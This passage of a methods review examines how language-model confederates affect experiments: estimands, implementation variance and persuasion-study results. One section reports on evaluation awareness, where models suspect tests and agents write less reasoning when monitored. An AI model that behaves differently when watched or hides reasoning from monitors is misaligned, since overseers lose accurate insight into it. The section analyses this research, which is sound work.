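Language models help most with the inflexibility of scripted confederates. Like the interviewers who departed from their scripts, they can answer an unexpected question or rephrase something a participant has misunderstood, but the researcher gives up control over the wording.

That is a large sacrifice, because limiting variety was one of the original reasons for using confederates. Kuhlen and Brennan cite a project whose researchers counted 7,000 ways to express the question "Which programmers work for department managers?" before they stopped. A script fixes one version, while a system prompt lets the model choose the wording of every sentence in every conversation. Wardle and colleagues contrast this with an earlier online game about fake news, in which a fixed decision tree determined every response. Researchers who use a language model typically write a paragraph of general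 instructions and don't directly control the model's choices after that.

Scripts also made the direction of cause and effect clear, because a participant can respond to a recording but cannot influence it. A responsive partner also reacts to the participant. If participants open up more in conversations where the partner is more sympathetic, the sympathy may have encouraged them, or their openness may have prompted the sympathy. Random assignment still supports a comparison between conditions, but it cannot show which moments in the conversation mattered.

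Software can enforce a compromise between a script and free conversation. In Ballot and colleagues' experiment, one copy of the model wrote an argument, a second rewrote it, and two more checked the result for refusals and admissions of being an AI. If the rewrite failed, participants saw the original. This procedure was the same for everyone and narrowed the range of possible replies, but it may have shown some participants a mixture of two styles.

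### A partner that suspects a test

Human confederates know that they are in an experiment, which is harmless in itself because the researcher has asked them to act. A language model's developer, however, trained it to behave in certain ways with ordinary users, and researchers may want to study how people respond to that behaviour. If the model treats the conversation as a test and changes its replies, participants will be responding to different behaviour from what they would encounter at home.

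Developers and governments already see signs of such suspicion in their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute examines advanced models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of the research by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

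These were alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, not studies with human participants. Such tests often place a model in a contrived situation where it could misbehave. A chat about a family quarrel contains fewer clues that it might be a test. The 96% also counts every run in which the model raised that possibility, even if it then carried on as usual.

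The effect of evaluation awareness on behaviour is much less clear than its frequency. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a different measure from Anthropic, the model's developer. In Anthropic's audits, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts contained internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Phoenix also reports OpenAI's finding that its agents write noticeably less of their reasoning when they know that a program is monitoring them, so awareness can change at least what a model puts in writing.

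Suspicion would distort an experiment's results most if it were more common in one condition than in another. A prompt to be cold, or to give bad advice confidently, looks more like a test than a prompt to be helpful. The model might then soften its coldness or hedge its bad advice, making the conditions differ less than the researcher intended. This is conjecture until someone measures how often models suspect a test while talking to real people. Where the model's reasoning is available, researchers could start by counting how often it mentions a study in each condition, though a low count would not rule out suspicion that the model didn't write down.

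## When does the variation bias a result, and when does it only add noise?

Some variation in a partner's behaviour does a study almost no harm, but some can make its conclusion wrong. The difference depends partly on how the researcher ran the study and partly on which effect they want to estimate. Researchers can study several effects in a conversation, and these are easy to confuse.

### Several causes in one conversation

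Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, separate the candidates with an imaginary experiment on political talk and attitudes to democratic institutions. The researcher randomly assigns each participant to a civil or an uncivil chatbot. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll both get the uncivil one, which opens both conversations the same way. The therapist soon calms it down, and someone reading only the transcript would find little incivility. The troll replies with an insult and the exchange escalates.

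Fresh and Shin define a separate estimand, the quantity a study sets out to estimate, for each of five things that could count as the cause. The condition is whatever the researcher assigned at random. The opening message is the first thing the chatbot writes. The policy is the rule, determined by a language-model confederate's implementation, that turns the conversation so far into the next message. A single message is one later reply, given everything before it. The realised conversation is the whole exchange as it happened.

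| Cause | Question | Does random assignment to a condition answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | What if people are assigned to the uncivil chatbot instead of the civil one? | Yes, on average |
| Opening message | What if the chatbot had begun differently? | Only if nothing else differs between the conditions |
| Policy | What if one chatbot were in use instead of another? | Yes, if the policy stays the same throughout the study |
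| Single message | What if the fifth reply had been ruder, after the same four exchanges? | No |
| Realised conversation | What if this person had had that conversation instead? | No |

A made-up example shows why the answers differ. Suppose half the participants are conciliatory and rate their trust in institutions at 6 out of 10, while the other half are combative and rate it at 4. Suppose no conversation changes anyone's mind. With the civil chatbot, everyone has a civil conversation. With the uncivil chatbot, the conciliatory half have civil conversations and the combative half have hostile ones. The average rating afterwards is 5 in both groups, so a researcher who compares them finds no effect, which is correct.

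A researcher who instead compares the transcripts within the uncivil group will find that people who had hostile conversations trust institutions two points less than people who had civil ones. This difference arises because the people who disliked institutions were also the ones who started fights; the hostility itself had no effect on trust. Random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, but people within the uncivil group still differed in ways that affected whether their conversations turned hostile.

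The assignment effect averages over everyone in the condition, including the therapist, who encountered almost no incivility. A small effect may therefore mean only that little of the treatment was delivered, as with the career agent's missing challenges.

Researchers sometimes estimate the effect of hostility itself by dividing the prompt's effect on the outcome by its effect on the share of hostile conversations. Suppose the uncivil prompt raises that share from 10% to 60% and lowers trust by 0.10 standard deviations. Dividing 0.10 by 0.50 gives 0.20 standard deviations, the estimated drop in trust from a hostile conversation among people whose conversation became hostile because of the prompt. Economists call this a local average treatment effect. It leaves out the therapist, whose conversation would have been civil with either chatbot.

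The division is valid only if the prompt affects trust solely through hostility and makes nobody's conversation less hostile. Both assumptions are doubtful, because an uncivil chatbot may also seem less expert or keep people talking longer, and some people answer rudeness by being especially polite. Fresh and Shin consider these assumptions demanding for conversations, and few live chats, if any, seem likely to meet them.

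The effect of a single message is even harder to estimate, partly because the same words can mean different things in different conversations. In one of Fresh and Shin's examples, the chatbot writes that it understands the participant's concern about democratic institutions. This sounds sincere after a respectful exchange but patronising after several dismissive replies. A fair comparison therefore needs participants who have had the same conversation up to that point and then receive different messages.

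Fresh and Shin worry that even this comparison could mislead, because traits that the transcript does not capture might influence both the next message and the outcome. That is a real danger with a human partner, who may notice things nobody wrote down, but the worry seems overstated for a language model that receives only text. If two participants have the same system prompt and identical transcripts, the model receives no other information about them, so chance decides which reply each one gets. In practice, no two participants have identical transcripts after a few turns. Researchers can address this by having the software choose at random between a civil and an uncivil reply at, say, the fifth turn. They can then estimate the average effect of an uncivil reply, compared with a civil one, at that turn among participants who reached it.

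### A model with two kinds of variation

For the assignment effect, a short equation is enough to show how conversation-level and implementation-level variation differ. Suppose some participants chat with a language-model confederate while a control group does not chat at all:

$$Y_i = \alpha + (\tau + b_j)\,T_i + c_i T_i + e_i$$

Here $Y_i$ is the outcome for participant $i$, and $\alpha$ is the average outcome without a chat. $T_i$ is 1 for participants who chat and 0 for the control group. $\tau$ is the effect of the chat averaged over all the implementations a researcher might reasonably have used, and $b_j$ is how far implementation $j$'s effect departs from that average. The conversation noise $c_i$ covers everything that made participant $i$'s chat more or less effective than usual for that implementation. The error $e_i$ covers all other differences between participants.

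Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group and $e_i$ has a standard deviation of 1, so that effects are in the usual standardised units. With no variation in the partner at all, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be 0.045. (The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance.) Now let the conversation noise have a standard deviation of 0.3, which is large beside most of the effects such studies look for:

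$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 0.3^2}{1000} + \frac{1}{1000}} \approx 0.046$$

The standard error has barely increased, and the loss of precision is equivalent to having about 4% fewer participants. Even if the conversation noise were as large as all the other differences between people combined, the standard error would rise only to 0.055.

Conversation noise does not need special analysis. It increases the spread of outcomes among the people who chatted, and the usual standard error already includes it because it is calculated from that spread.

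Implementation-level variation behaves differently because everyone in the study shares it. Suppose that effects differ across reasonable implementations with a standard deviation of 0.10. A study with $m$ implementations, chosen independently, and $n$ people per group then estimates the average effect $\tau$ with an uncertainty of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10^2}{m} + \frac{1 + 0.3^2}{n} + \frac{1}{n}}$$

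| Implementations | People per group | Uncertainty about the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.110 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.064 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 (one for each person who chats) | 1,000 | 0.046 |

Recruiting 18,000 more people barely helps, because they all talk to the same partner, but dividing the original sample among five implementations helps a great deal. If each person had a different implementation, the variation between implementations would average out just as conversation noise does.

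Suppose the study with one implementation finds an effect of 0.20, with a standard 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.29. An interval for the effect across implementations in general should be wider, from −0.02 to 0.42, but the researcher could not calculate it from a single implementation. With five implementations, a researcher could roughly estimate such an interval, which would run from about 0.05 to 0.35.

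The error can also produce false positives. If the average effect across implementations were exactly zero, the usual test with one implementation and 1,000 people per group would still give a significant result 42% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 10,000 per group, it would do so 78% of the time, because the particular implementation really does have an effect and a larger sample is better at detecting it. The mistake is to attribute that effect to chatbots, warmth, or flattery in general.

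These results depend on the standard deviation of 0.10 across implementations, which is only an illustration. If it were 0.02, a study with one implementation would have an uncertainty of 0.050, and the variation would not be a concern. Experiments that estimate effects separately for each model and prompt, such as *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), can show which figure is closer to the truth.

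Even the labels in a prompt can change a model's answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes a test of moral dilemmas in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the GPT models' preferences. The models in that test were subjects rather than confederates.

In many experiments both groups talk to a model, as in the quarrel experiment with its agreeing and disagreeing chatbots. There $b_j$ describes how the difference between the two conditions changes from one implementation to another. A newer model that made both chatbots more persuasive by the same amount would leave that difference unchanged, but one that made only the agreeing chatbot more persuasive would change it.

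### Words, faces and therapists

Psychologists have long had this problem with their materials. In 1973 Herbert Clark pointed out that language researchers tested whether their results would hold for other people but not for other words. A researcher who finds that people remember one list of words better than another usually wants to draw a conclusion about two kinds of word. But the usual analysis averages each person's score over each list, so a few memorable words might account for the difference.

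Statisticians treat a factor as random when the items in a study stand for others that the researcher could have used, and as fixed when only those items matter. The review *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) counts words, photographs of faces and therapists as random factors if the researcher wants to generalise beyond the ones in the study. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), by the same three psychologists, showed that analyses which ignore one of the random factors can be substantially biased. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with language materials and found that, in extreme cases, the false-positive rate could be at least ten times the intended rate.

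Therapists are the closest parallel to confederates. Suppose one therapist treats 500 depressed patients with a new method and another treats 500 with the standard one. If the first therapist's patients did better, the method might be more effective, or the therapist might be. Adding patients would make the comparison between the two therapists more precise, but it would not show which explanation was right. A trial needs many therapists for the same reason that it needs many patients. Most experiments with language-model confederates resemble the trial with two therapists because they use a single system prompt for each condition.

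Judd and colleagues recommend having each item appear in both conditions where possible. For example, if every therapist delivers both therapies, a therapist's general skill benefits both and cancels out in the comparison. In experiments with confederates, the same model snapshot normally runs in both conditions, so a model that is charming with everyone gives neither an advantage. But each system prompt is used in only one condition, so any peculiarity in its wording counts as part of that condition's effect.

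Having too few items can limit a study however many participants it has. Judd and colleagues calculated the chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of 0.5 with 8 or 32 items and from 4 to 4,096 participants. When the items were few or varied a lot, adding participants stopped raising that chance well before it reached certainty. They report that studies in one research area averaged 80 participants and only 12 items. The quarrel experiment had 800 participants and two prompts.

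Their review also explains why conversation-level variation does so little harm. A design is always more powerful when each participant sees different items than when everyone sees the same ones. If 30 people each respond to 15 items, the study uses 15 items in total when everyone gets the same set and 450 when everyone gets a different set. A language model likewise produces new material for every participant with no extra effort, but all of it comes from one model following one prompt.

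#### Objections to treating implementations as a sample

*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) argues that a random effect does not require a random draw, because it reflects that the researcher could have chosen other items. By this reasoning, prompts can be treated as a random effect even though researchers don't sample them from a population, but write one that seems sensible and perhaps a few variants. Researchers already treat participants as random, though they are rarely a random sample of humanity.

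The average effect across implementations of a language-model confederate depends on which population of implementations it describes. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (Ben-Michael and Branson, 2026) defines the effect of an attribute of a text or image as an average over a stated distribution of treatments, and notes that the effect changes with the distribution. Similarly, an average that gives every available model equal weight can differ from one that weights each model by its number of users. Five prompts by the same author will probably resemble one another more than five prompts from different laboratories, so the spread among them will understate the variation among implementations.

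Treating items as random can also lead researchers to miss real effects. Forster and Dickinson found that the corrected tests were very conservative when items hardly differed. A researcher who has good evidence that wording makes little difference therefore loses statistical power by treating wording as random.

Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, argue that a study needs several examples of a category whenever the examples might differ from one another. Two warm system prompts almost certainly would differ, but whether they would differ enough to change a result has to be tested.

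### Hidden versions of the treatment

Causal inference usually assumes that a treatment comes in one version. If a bottle labelled as one drug holds tablets of two strengths, "the effect of the drug" has no single meaning. Fresh and Shin include the single-version assumption among those they make for the assignment effect, and a language-model confederate seems to violate it in every conversation.

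The variation does not bias the result as long as the chances stay the same. A policy that involves random draws is still one policy, and its effect is an average over the range of possible conversations, which is the same for every participant. Similarly, thoroughly mixing tablets of two strengths and giving everyone a random handful would yield a good estimate of the mixture's effect.

Problems arise when the mix of model versions changes and nobody records it. Suppose a study compares people who chat with a model to a control group that does not chat, and the provider updates the model halfway through. If the effect of chatting is 0.10 before the update and 0.30 after it, with equal numbers of participants in each period, the study will report about 0.20. This average is correct for the people who took part, but neither version of the model has that effect, and a laboratory that repeats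 the study with the new version should expect 0.30.

Fresh and Shin add an assumption specific to policies, that no participant's conversation affects another's. Their example of a violation is a chatbot that learns which arguments work on people who distrust elections and then uses them on later participants. A shared account with memory turned on could have this effect, and so could a system that searches a growing store of past chats. Participants' outcomes would then depend on one another, so the study would contain less information than its sample size suggests.

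Human confederates easily break this assumption because they tire and learn from session to session. Fresh and Shin note that a human partner's policy also can't be separated from the person, whose patience and temper are part of the treatment whatever the instructions say.

### Where bias comes from

Random variation between conversations doesn't bias the estimated effect. The problems below either bias the estimate or lead researchers to attribute the effect to the wrong cause, and a larger sample would give a more precise estimate without correcting either error.

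#### Prompts that change more than one thing

When a prompt for warmth also makes the replies longer, the study correctly estimates the effect of the prompt but not the effect of warmth. Fresh and Shin call this feature bundling. They point out that it would remain even if the researcher could assign individual messages at random, because an uncivil message also tends to be more emotional or to reveal something about the speaker.

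Ben-Michael and Branson describe the same problem for text and images. Suppose a researcher samples social media posts with and without profanity to study the effect of swearing. The posts may also differ in topic, so that the two groups of participants read about different things. Randomly assigning participants cannot remove this confounding, because the treatments themselves differ in topic.

Holding other features constant can make a result less representative. Ben-Michael and Branson discuss an experiment by Barnum and colleagues in which participants watched one of four professionally made videos of a crime. The videos varied the race of the victim and the attacker and kept much else the same, including the location. This control supports a conclusion about race, but the conclusion rests on four videos. A random sample of real footage would be more representative but would bring back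 all the differences that usually accompany race. Similarly, although researchers isolate warmth better when they make a warm chatbot and a neutral one write replies of equal length, they may be studying a terse kind of warmth that people seldom encounter.

#### Updates combined with unequal allocation

An update that raises the outcome equally in both conditions doesn't bias the comparison if the researcher assigns people to the two chatbots in equal proportions throughout the study, but it does if the proportions change over time. Suppose a study assigns 1,000 people to a warm chatbot and 1,000 to a neutral one, and an update partway through raises trust by 0.20 standard deviations with either chatbot. The researcher recruits 700 people for the warm condition and 300 for the neutral one before the update, then 300 and 700 after it. The update adds 0.06 to the warm average (30% of 0.20)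 and 0.14 to the neutral average (70% of 0.20), so the study understates the effect of warmth by 0.08, nearly twice the standard error.

This can easily happen even when researchers are careful. They may run the conditions one after the other, add a third when a reviewer asks for it, or use software that assigns more participants to whichever condition is doing better.

#### Refusals and dropout that differ between conditions

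A model may refuse to continue some conversations, and it will probably refuse more often when researchers instruct it to be rude or to argue for something false. Suppose an experiment compares how a civil and an uncivil chatbot affect trust in institutions, and neither has any effect. One participant in ten is hostile, and hostile participants trust institutions one standard deviation less, on average, than the others. The uncivil chatbot refuses to continue with every hostile participant, and the researcher discards those conversations as failed. The civil chatbot completes all of its conversations. The uncivil group then appears to trust institutions 0.10 standard deviations more than the civil group, because it has lost its hostile participants.

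Keeping participants whom the chatbot refused in the analysis avoids the bias that excluding them can cause. The result then describes the effect of a chatbot that sometimes refuses, which is a real treatment, though weaker than the one the researcher designed. Participants who leave are a harder problem because they usually provide no outcome data. Equal dropout rates across conditions are reassuring but don't rule out bias, because a rude chatbot may drive away sensitive people while a dull one drives away the same number of busy people.

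#### Adjusting for what happened in the conversation

Researchers often adjust for differences between participants, such as age or earlier attitudes, which is safe when they measured those differences before the chat. Adjusting for the conversation's length, its tone or the number of arguments the chatbot made is unsafe, because the participant helped to produce all of these. This is the same mistake as comparing hostile transcripts with civil ones.

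Researchers are most tempted to keep only the good transcripts when the partner has not followed its instructions. In the therapist and troll example, keeping only the hostile conversations from the uncivil group would mean comparing trolls with a civil group that still included everyone. Incivility would then appear to lower trust by one point even though it had no effect. The size of the bias depends on how many conversations the researcher removes. In Wang's comparison of two emotional styles, more than 95% of transcripts were faithful, so removing the rest could not have changed the result much. Removing 40% of a study's transcripts could change it substantially.

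Counting features over the whole conversation does not help either. Fresh and Shin show that the count inherits whatever confounding affected the individual remarks. Comparing people by the number of uncivil remarks they received seems reasonable, since ten may do harm where one does nothing, but the people who received ten were also the most likely to provoke them.

### When the study is about one product

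A researcher who used one implementation can reply that the study was about that implementation. For example, a company choosing between two system prompts for its customer-service chatbot wants to know what will happen if it uses one of these two, not the average over all reasonable prompts. Fresh and Shin's policy effect measures this. In the equation, the company wants $\tau + b_j$ for its own $j$, and the standard error of 0.046 is the right one.

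One implementation is also enough to show that an effect is possible. If one chatbot can talk people out of a conspiracy theory, then it is possible for a chatbot to do so, even if others can't.

When an analysis treats its materials as fixed, the results extend to new participants only if those participants see exactly the same materials, as Wolsiefer states in a paper on implicit measures of attitudes. For a chatbot, this means the same implementation. A product name does not guarantee that, and the implementation may no longer exist by the time the study appears.

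Researchers often don't test the product that people use at home. The typical study accesses a commercial model through its programming interface and adds the researcher's own system prompt, so the model may behave differently from the consumer product. A claim limited to that combination of model and prompt is safe, but few people outside the laboratory will ever use that combination.

Published claims are seldom so narrow. The title of the quarrel paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions*, is a claim about flattering AI in general, but the paper's live experiment used one model and one flattering prompt. The claim may well be true, but the confidence interval reported with it describes how the result would vary with other participants, not with other flattering chatbots. Yarkoni argues in *The generalizability crisis* (2022) that this mismatch is common throughout psychology.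 Researchers routinely model differences between people but seldom model differences between stimuli, tasks or research sites, although they clearly mean to generalise over those as well.

Naming the snapshot in the title would remove only part of the mismatch. A claim that warmth raises trust in one dated version of GPT-4o still generalises across warm prompts, because another researcher could have written a different one for the same model. To avoid generalising over implementations, researchers could claim only that one specific prompt raised trust more than another on that snapshot with those settings. Few researchers would run an experiment to learn that unless they planned to use the prompt.

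## How much do the model and prompt change the results of persuasion experiments?

Persuasion research offers the best evidence on whether a result from one language-model confederate holds for others. Several teams have repeated similar experiments with newer models, and some have randomly assigned participants to different models and prompts within one study. When researchers tell a model to persuade, the average participant nearly always moves in the intended direction. How far participants move depends on the implementation, and researchers' explanations of why they move differ even more.

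### The conspiracy-belief experiments

The best-known experiments are in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A model condensed each answer into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which took 8.4 minutes on average. In the treatment group, the system prompt instructed the model to "very effectively persuade" the participant to give up the belief, and the model also received the participant's reasons and rating. The control group discussed an unrelated topic.

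Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). After the conversation, 27.4% of the treatment group rated their theory below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Belief had not rebounded significantly after ten days or two months. In a second experiment, with a differently worded opening question, the effect was 12.3 points.

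Costello, Pennycook and Rand later repeated their experiment with two other models, GPT-4 and then GPT-5.2, in *Just the Facts* (2026). Ballot and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 for their debates about COVID-19.

| Experiment | Model | Fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues (2024), first experiment | GPT-4 Turbo | 16.8 |
| Costello and colleagues (2024), second experiment | GPT-4 Turbo | 12.3 |
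| Costello and colleagues (2026), first experiment | GPT-4 | 10.9 (no control group) |
| Costello and colleagues (2026), second experiment | GPT-5.2 | 13.1 |
| Ballot and colleagues, partner labelled AI | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.9 |

Belief fell in every experiment. The drops varied in size, but this is weak evidence of differences between the models because the samples and topics also varied. Even the two 2024 experiments, which used the same model, differed by 4.5 points. Ballot and colleagues' result is the most independent check, since Costello, Pennycook and Rand also worked on Boissin and colleagues' study of the AI and "expert" labels.

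The 2026 GPT-4 experiment also compared randomly assigned system prompts. Belief fell by 10.9 points with a prompt close to the original, and by 11.6 points with a prompt to inform rather than persuade. A prompt to keep replies as short as possible roughly halved their length, and belief fell by 13.8 points. Only the prompt to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument clearly failed, lowering belief by just 3.8 points. With that prompt, the model still said the theory was false, but relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling.

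These results make it less likely that the original finding depended on one model or a prompt that happened to work, but they don't show that the successful prompts were equally effective. With about 130 people per variant, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, which is more than half the original prompt's effect. If a prompt had been a third less effective than the original, the experiment would probably have missed the difference.

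Costello and colleagues had also planned a randomised comparison of models. They preregistered two versions of Meta's Llama and later added GPT-3.5. But they ran all three only as a pilot, with 173 participants after screening, and left them out of the analysis.

A prompt that gives the model the opposite goal can reverse the effect. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory talked with a model that argued either for it or against it. The two prompts are different treatments, so this reversal isn't evidence that the method is unreliable.

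### What makes a chatbot more persuasive?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models. Each model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. They also randomly assigned one of eight system prompts to each conversation, partly because small changes in wording can affect a model.

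They also studied post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. In their most successful method, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and the participant saw only that one.

| Change | Extra persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 |
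| Choosing the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 0.6 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025, instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |

The largest difference in the table is between two snapshots with the same product name. Compared with a control group, the August snapshot moved opinions by 8.6 points and the newer March snapshot by 11.8, an increase of more than a third. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap to post-training because they believe the two versions are the same size, although OpenAI has not published the details. The March snapshot's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower.

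The prompt mattered too. The basic prompt, which said only to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the one that asked for facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the basic prompt: deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing, and moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values. The gain from asking for facts and evidence was larger for the March GPT-4o than for the August one.

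Estimates of how long persuasion lasts vary even more than estimates of its immediate size. Costello and colleagues found no significant loss after two months, but only 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political attitudes remained after one month in the British experiments. In the later *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. Changed beliefs about one conspiracy theory may last longer than changed opinions about tax or housing, but none of these studies separates that possibility from the influence of the model and prompt.

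### The best prompt depends on the model

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le tested whether the information prompt would work as well elsewhere. They ran two experiments with 19,145 Americans, on raising the minimum wage and on cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. They randomly assigned participants who talked with a chatbot to one of four models and to either the information prompt or a plain instruction to persuade. The figures below show how many percentage points each combination added to the share of people who supported the chatbot's position, compared with a placebo group.

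| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| *August 2025* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| *November 2025* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

All 16 estimates are well above zero, but the information prompt had no consistent advantage. Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that it makes Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT less persuasive. The evidence is stronger for GPT, because the drop was large with two different GPT models, while the gains for Claude and Grok were small enough to be chance. The drop doesn't apply to all OpenAI models, since GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had benefited most from the same prompt in Britain.

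Chen, Kalla and Le also describe a stable ranking, with Claude the most persuasive and Grok the least. Averaged over the two prompts, Claude came first in both experiments, but Grok came last only in November. In August it was about level with GPT-4.1. The ranking is even less stable for each prompt separately. In November, GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. Two laboratories that tested the four models, each with a different one of these prompts, could have drawn opposite conclusions about GPT-5.

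After an approximate correction for chance, the standard deviation of the effects across the table's eight combinations is about 2 percentage points in the August experiment and 3.5 in the November one. A yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of at most 50 points, so these figures are at least 0.04 and 0.07 in standardised units. They fall between the 0.02 and 0.10 used earlier to illustrate harmless and harmful variation. Eight combinations are too few for a precise estimate, and each prompt had only one wording, so other reasonable wordings could add to the spread.

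Whether a spread of this size matters depends on the comparison. The average effect was about 16 points in both experiments, so an implementation with no effect would be more than four standard deviations from the average. A researcher who uses one capable model to test whether a chatbot can change political opinions is therefore unlikely to get the direction wrong. But the choice of model could determine whether the researcher finds that facts work better than a plain appeal, because the difference between those two prompts ranged from a gain of 3.3 points to a loss of 9.4.

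A nonsignificant difference between models does not show that they are interchangeable. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared how often shoppers chose a sponsored product after talking with one of five models. When the prompt called for subtle persuasion, the rate ranged from 28.7% to 50.6%, but no two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Every rate was above the 20% expected by chance, which supports the researchers' conclusion that no single model was responsible for the overall effect. But the groups were small. One had 80 people, and the confidence interval for its rate was 20 percentage points wide.

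Another common check with a similar limit is to repeat the main analysis with the model as a fixed effect, as *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) does. This adjusts for average differences between the models' participants, but it doesn't estimate how much the treatment's effect varies from model to model.

### Comparisons with human persuaders

Whether AI is more persuasive than people is harder to answer than whether it persuades at all, and the answer has changed with the models, prompts and human opponents.

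In *Testing the limits of large language models in debating humans* (Flamino, Modi and colleagues, 2025), agents posed as people in a debating game. The agents ran on a combination of GPT-4 and Llama 2, both from 2023. Up to six anonymous players talked in pairs about which diet best combined nutrition with concern for the climate, and earned points for changing one another's minds. Some games had three students and three agents, and the students learned about the agents only at the end.

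The agents blended in and kept to the topic better than the students did, but they were much less persuasive. Humans switched diets on 39 of 295 occasions (13%) when they talked with another human, but on only 4 of 134 occasions (3%) when they talked with an agent. Four switches are too few to estimate the gap precisely, though the researchers also found a clear difference using a statistical model. Humans also rated the agents as less confident than other humans.

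The agents were also easier to persuade, changing their minds after 43 of 134 conversations with a human. A group that includes a language-model confederate could therefore reach agreement differently from a group of people, even if the other participants notice nothing odd. The prompts gave each agent a personality, including a degree of stubbornness, so the results reflect those personalities as well as the underlying models.

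Two experiments with newer models found chatbots about as persuasive as videos of people. The first, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 5,198 Americans to watch a placebo video, watch a three-minute video of a teacher, or talk with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The teacher and the chatbot both argued for cheaper tuition for undocumented students. Compared with the placebo, the chatbot raised support for immigrants by 0.363 points on a five-point index and the teacher by 0.349, a difference chance could easily explain. After five weeks, the effects were 0.206 and 0.196.

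The chatbot was prompted to identify itself as either a human or an AI. The estimated difference in the two prompts' effects was 0.00 points, with a standard error of 0.033, so a difference of up to about 18% of the chatbot's effect in either direction is still plausible. This comparison tested the label, not different ways of persuading. The researchers had already run four pilot studies with multiple prompts and read the transcripts to see whether the chatbot followed instructions and seemed persuasive. Their result therefore describes a prompt they had worked to improve.

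Their second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. The advertisements did slightly better on the five-point scale, by 0.059 points, but the share of people who supported the policy did not differ.

Later that year, newer chatbots beat the advertisements. In the August experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, the four models together raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the human video. Better models may not be the only reason, because the chatbots also had different prompts and wrote far more. They wrote 614 words in a typical conversation, compared with 281 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the earlier experiment. The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the human video blank, so the researchers used an estimate from their earlier study.

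Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared six newer models with people who had much more reason to do well, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who researched the issues in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models moved British participants' opinions by about 13.9 points out of 100, while the debaters moved them by 8.3. When the researchers instructed the AI to write messages of about 50 words and made it wait about 90 seconds before replying, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it only matched the strongest human group, debaters who had received extra coaching.

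The same study suggests that human persuaders differed little in persuasiveness. Within each group, such as crowd workers or debaters, the standard deviation between persuaders was about 0.7 points. Replacing one crowd worker with another would usually have changed the results less than replacing the August GPT-4o with the March one did in the 2025 experiments. The estimate is rough because most persuaders had only about 8 to 25 conversations each. People might also differ more face to face, where voice and manner matter.

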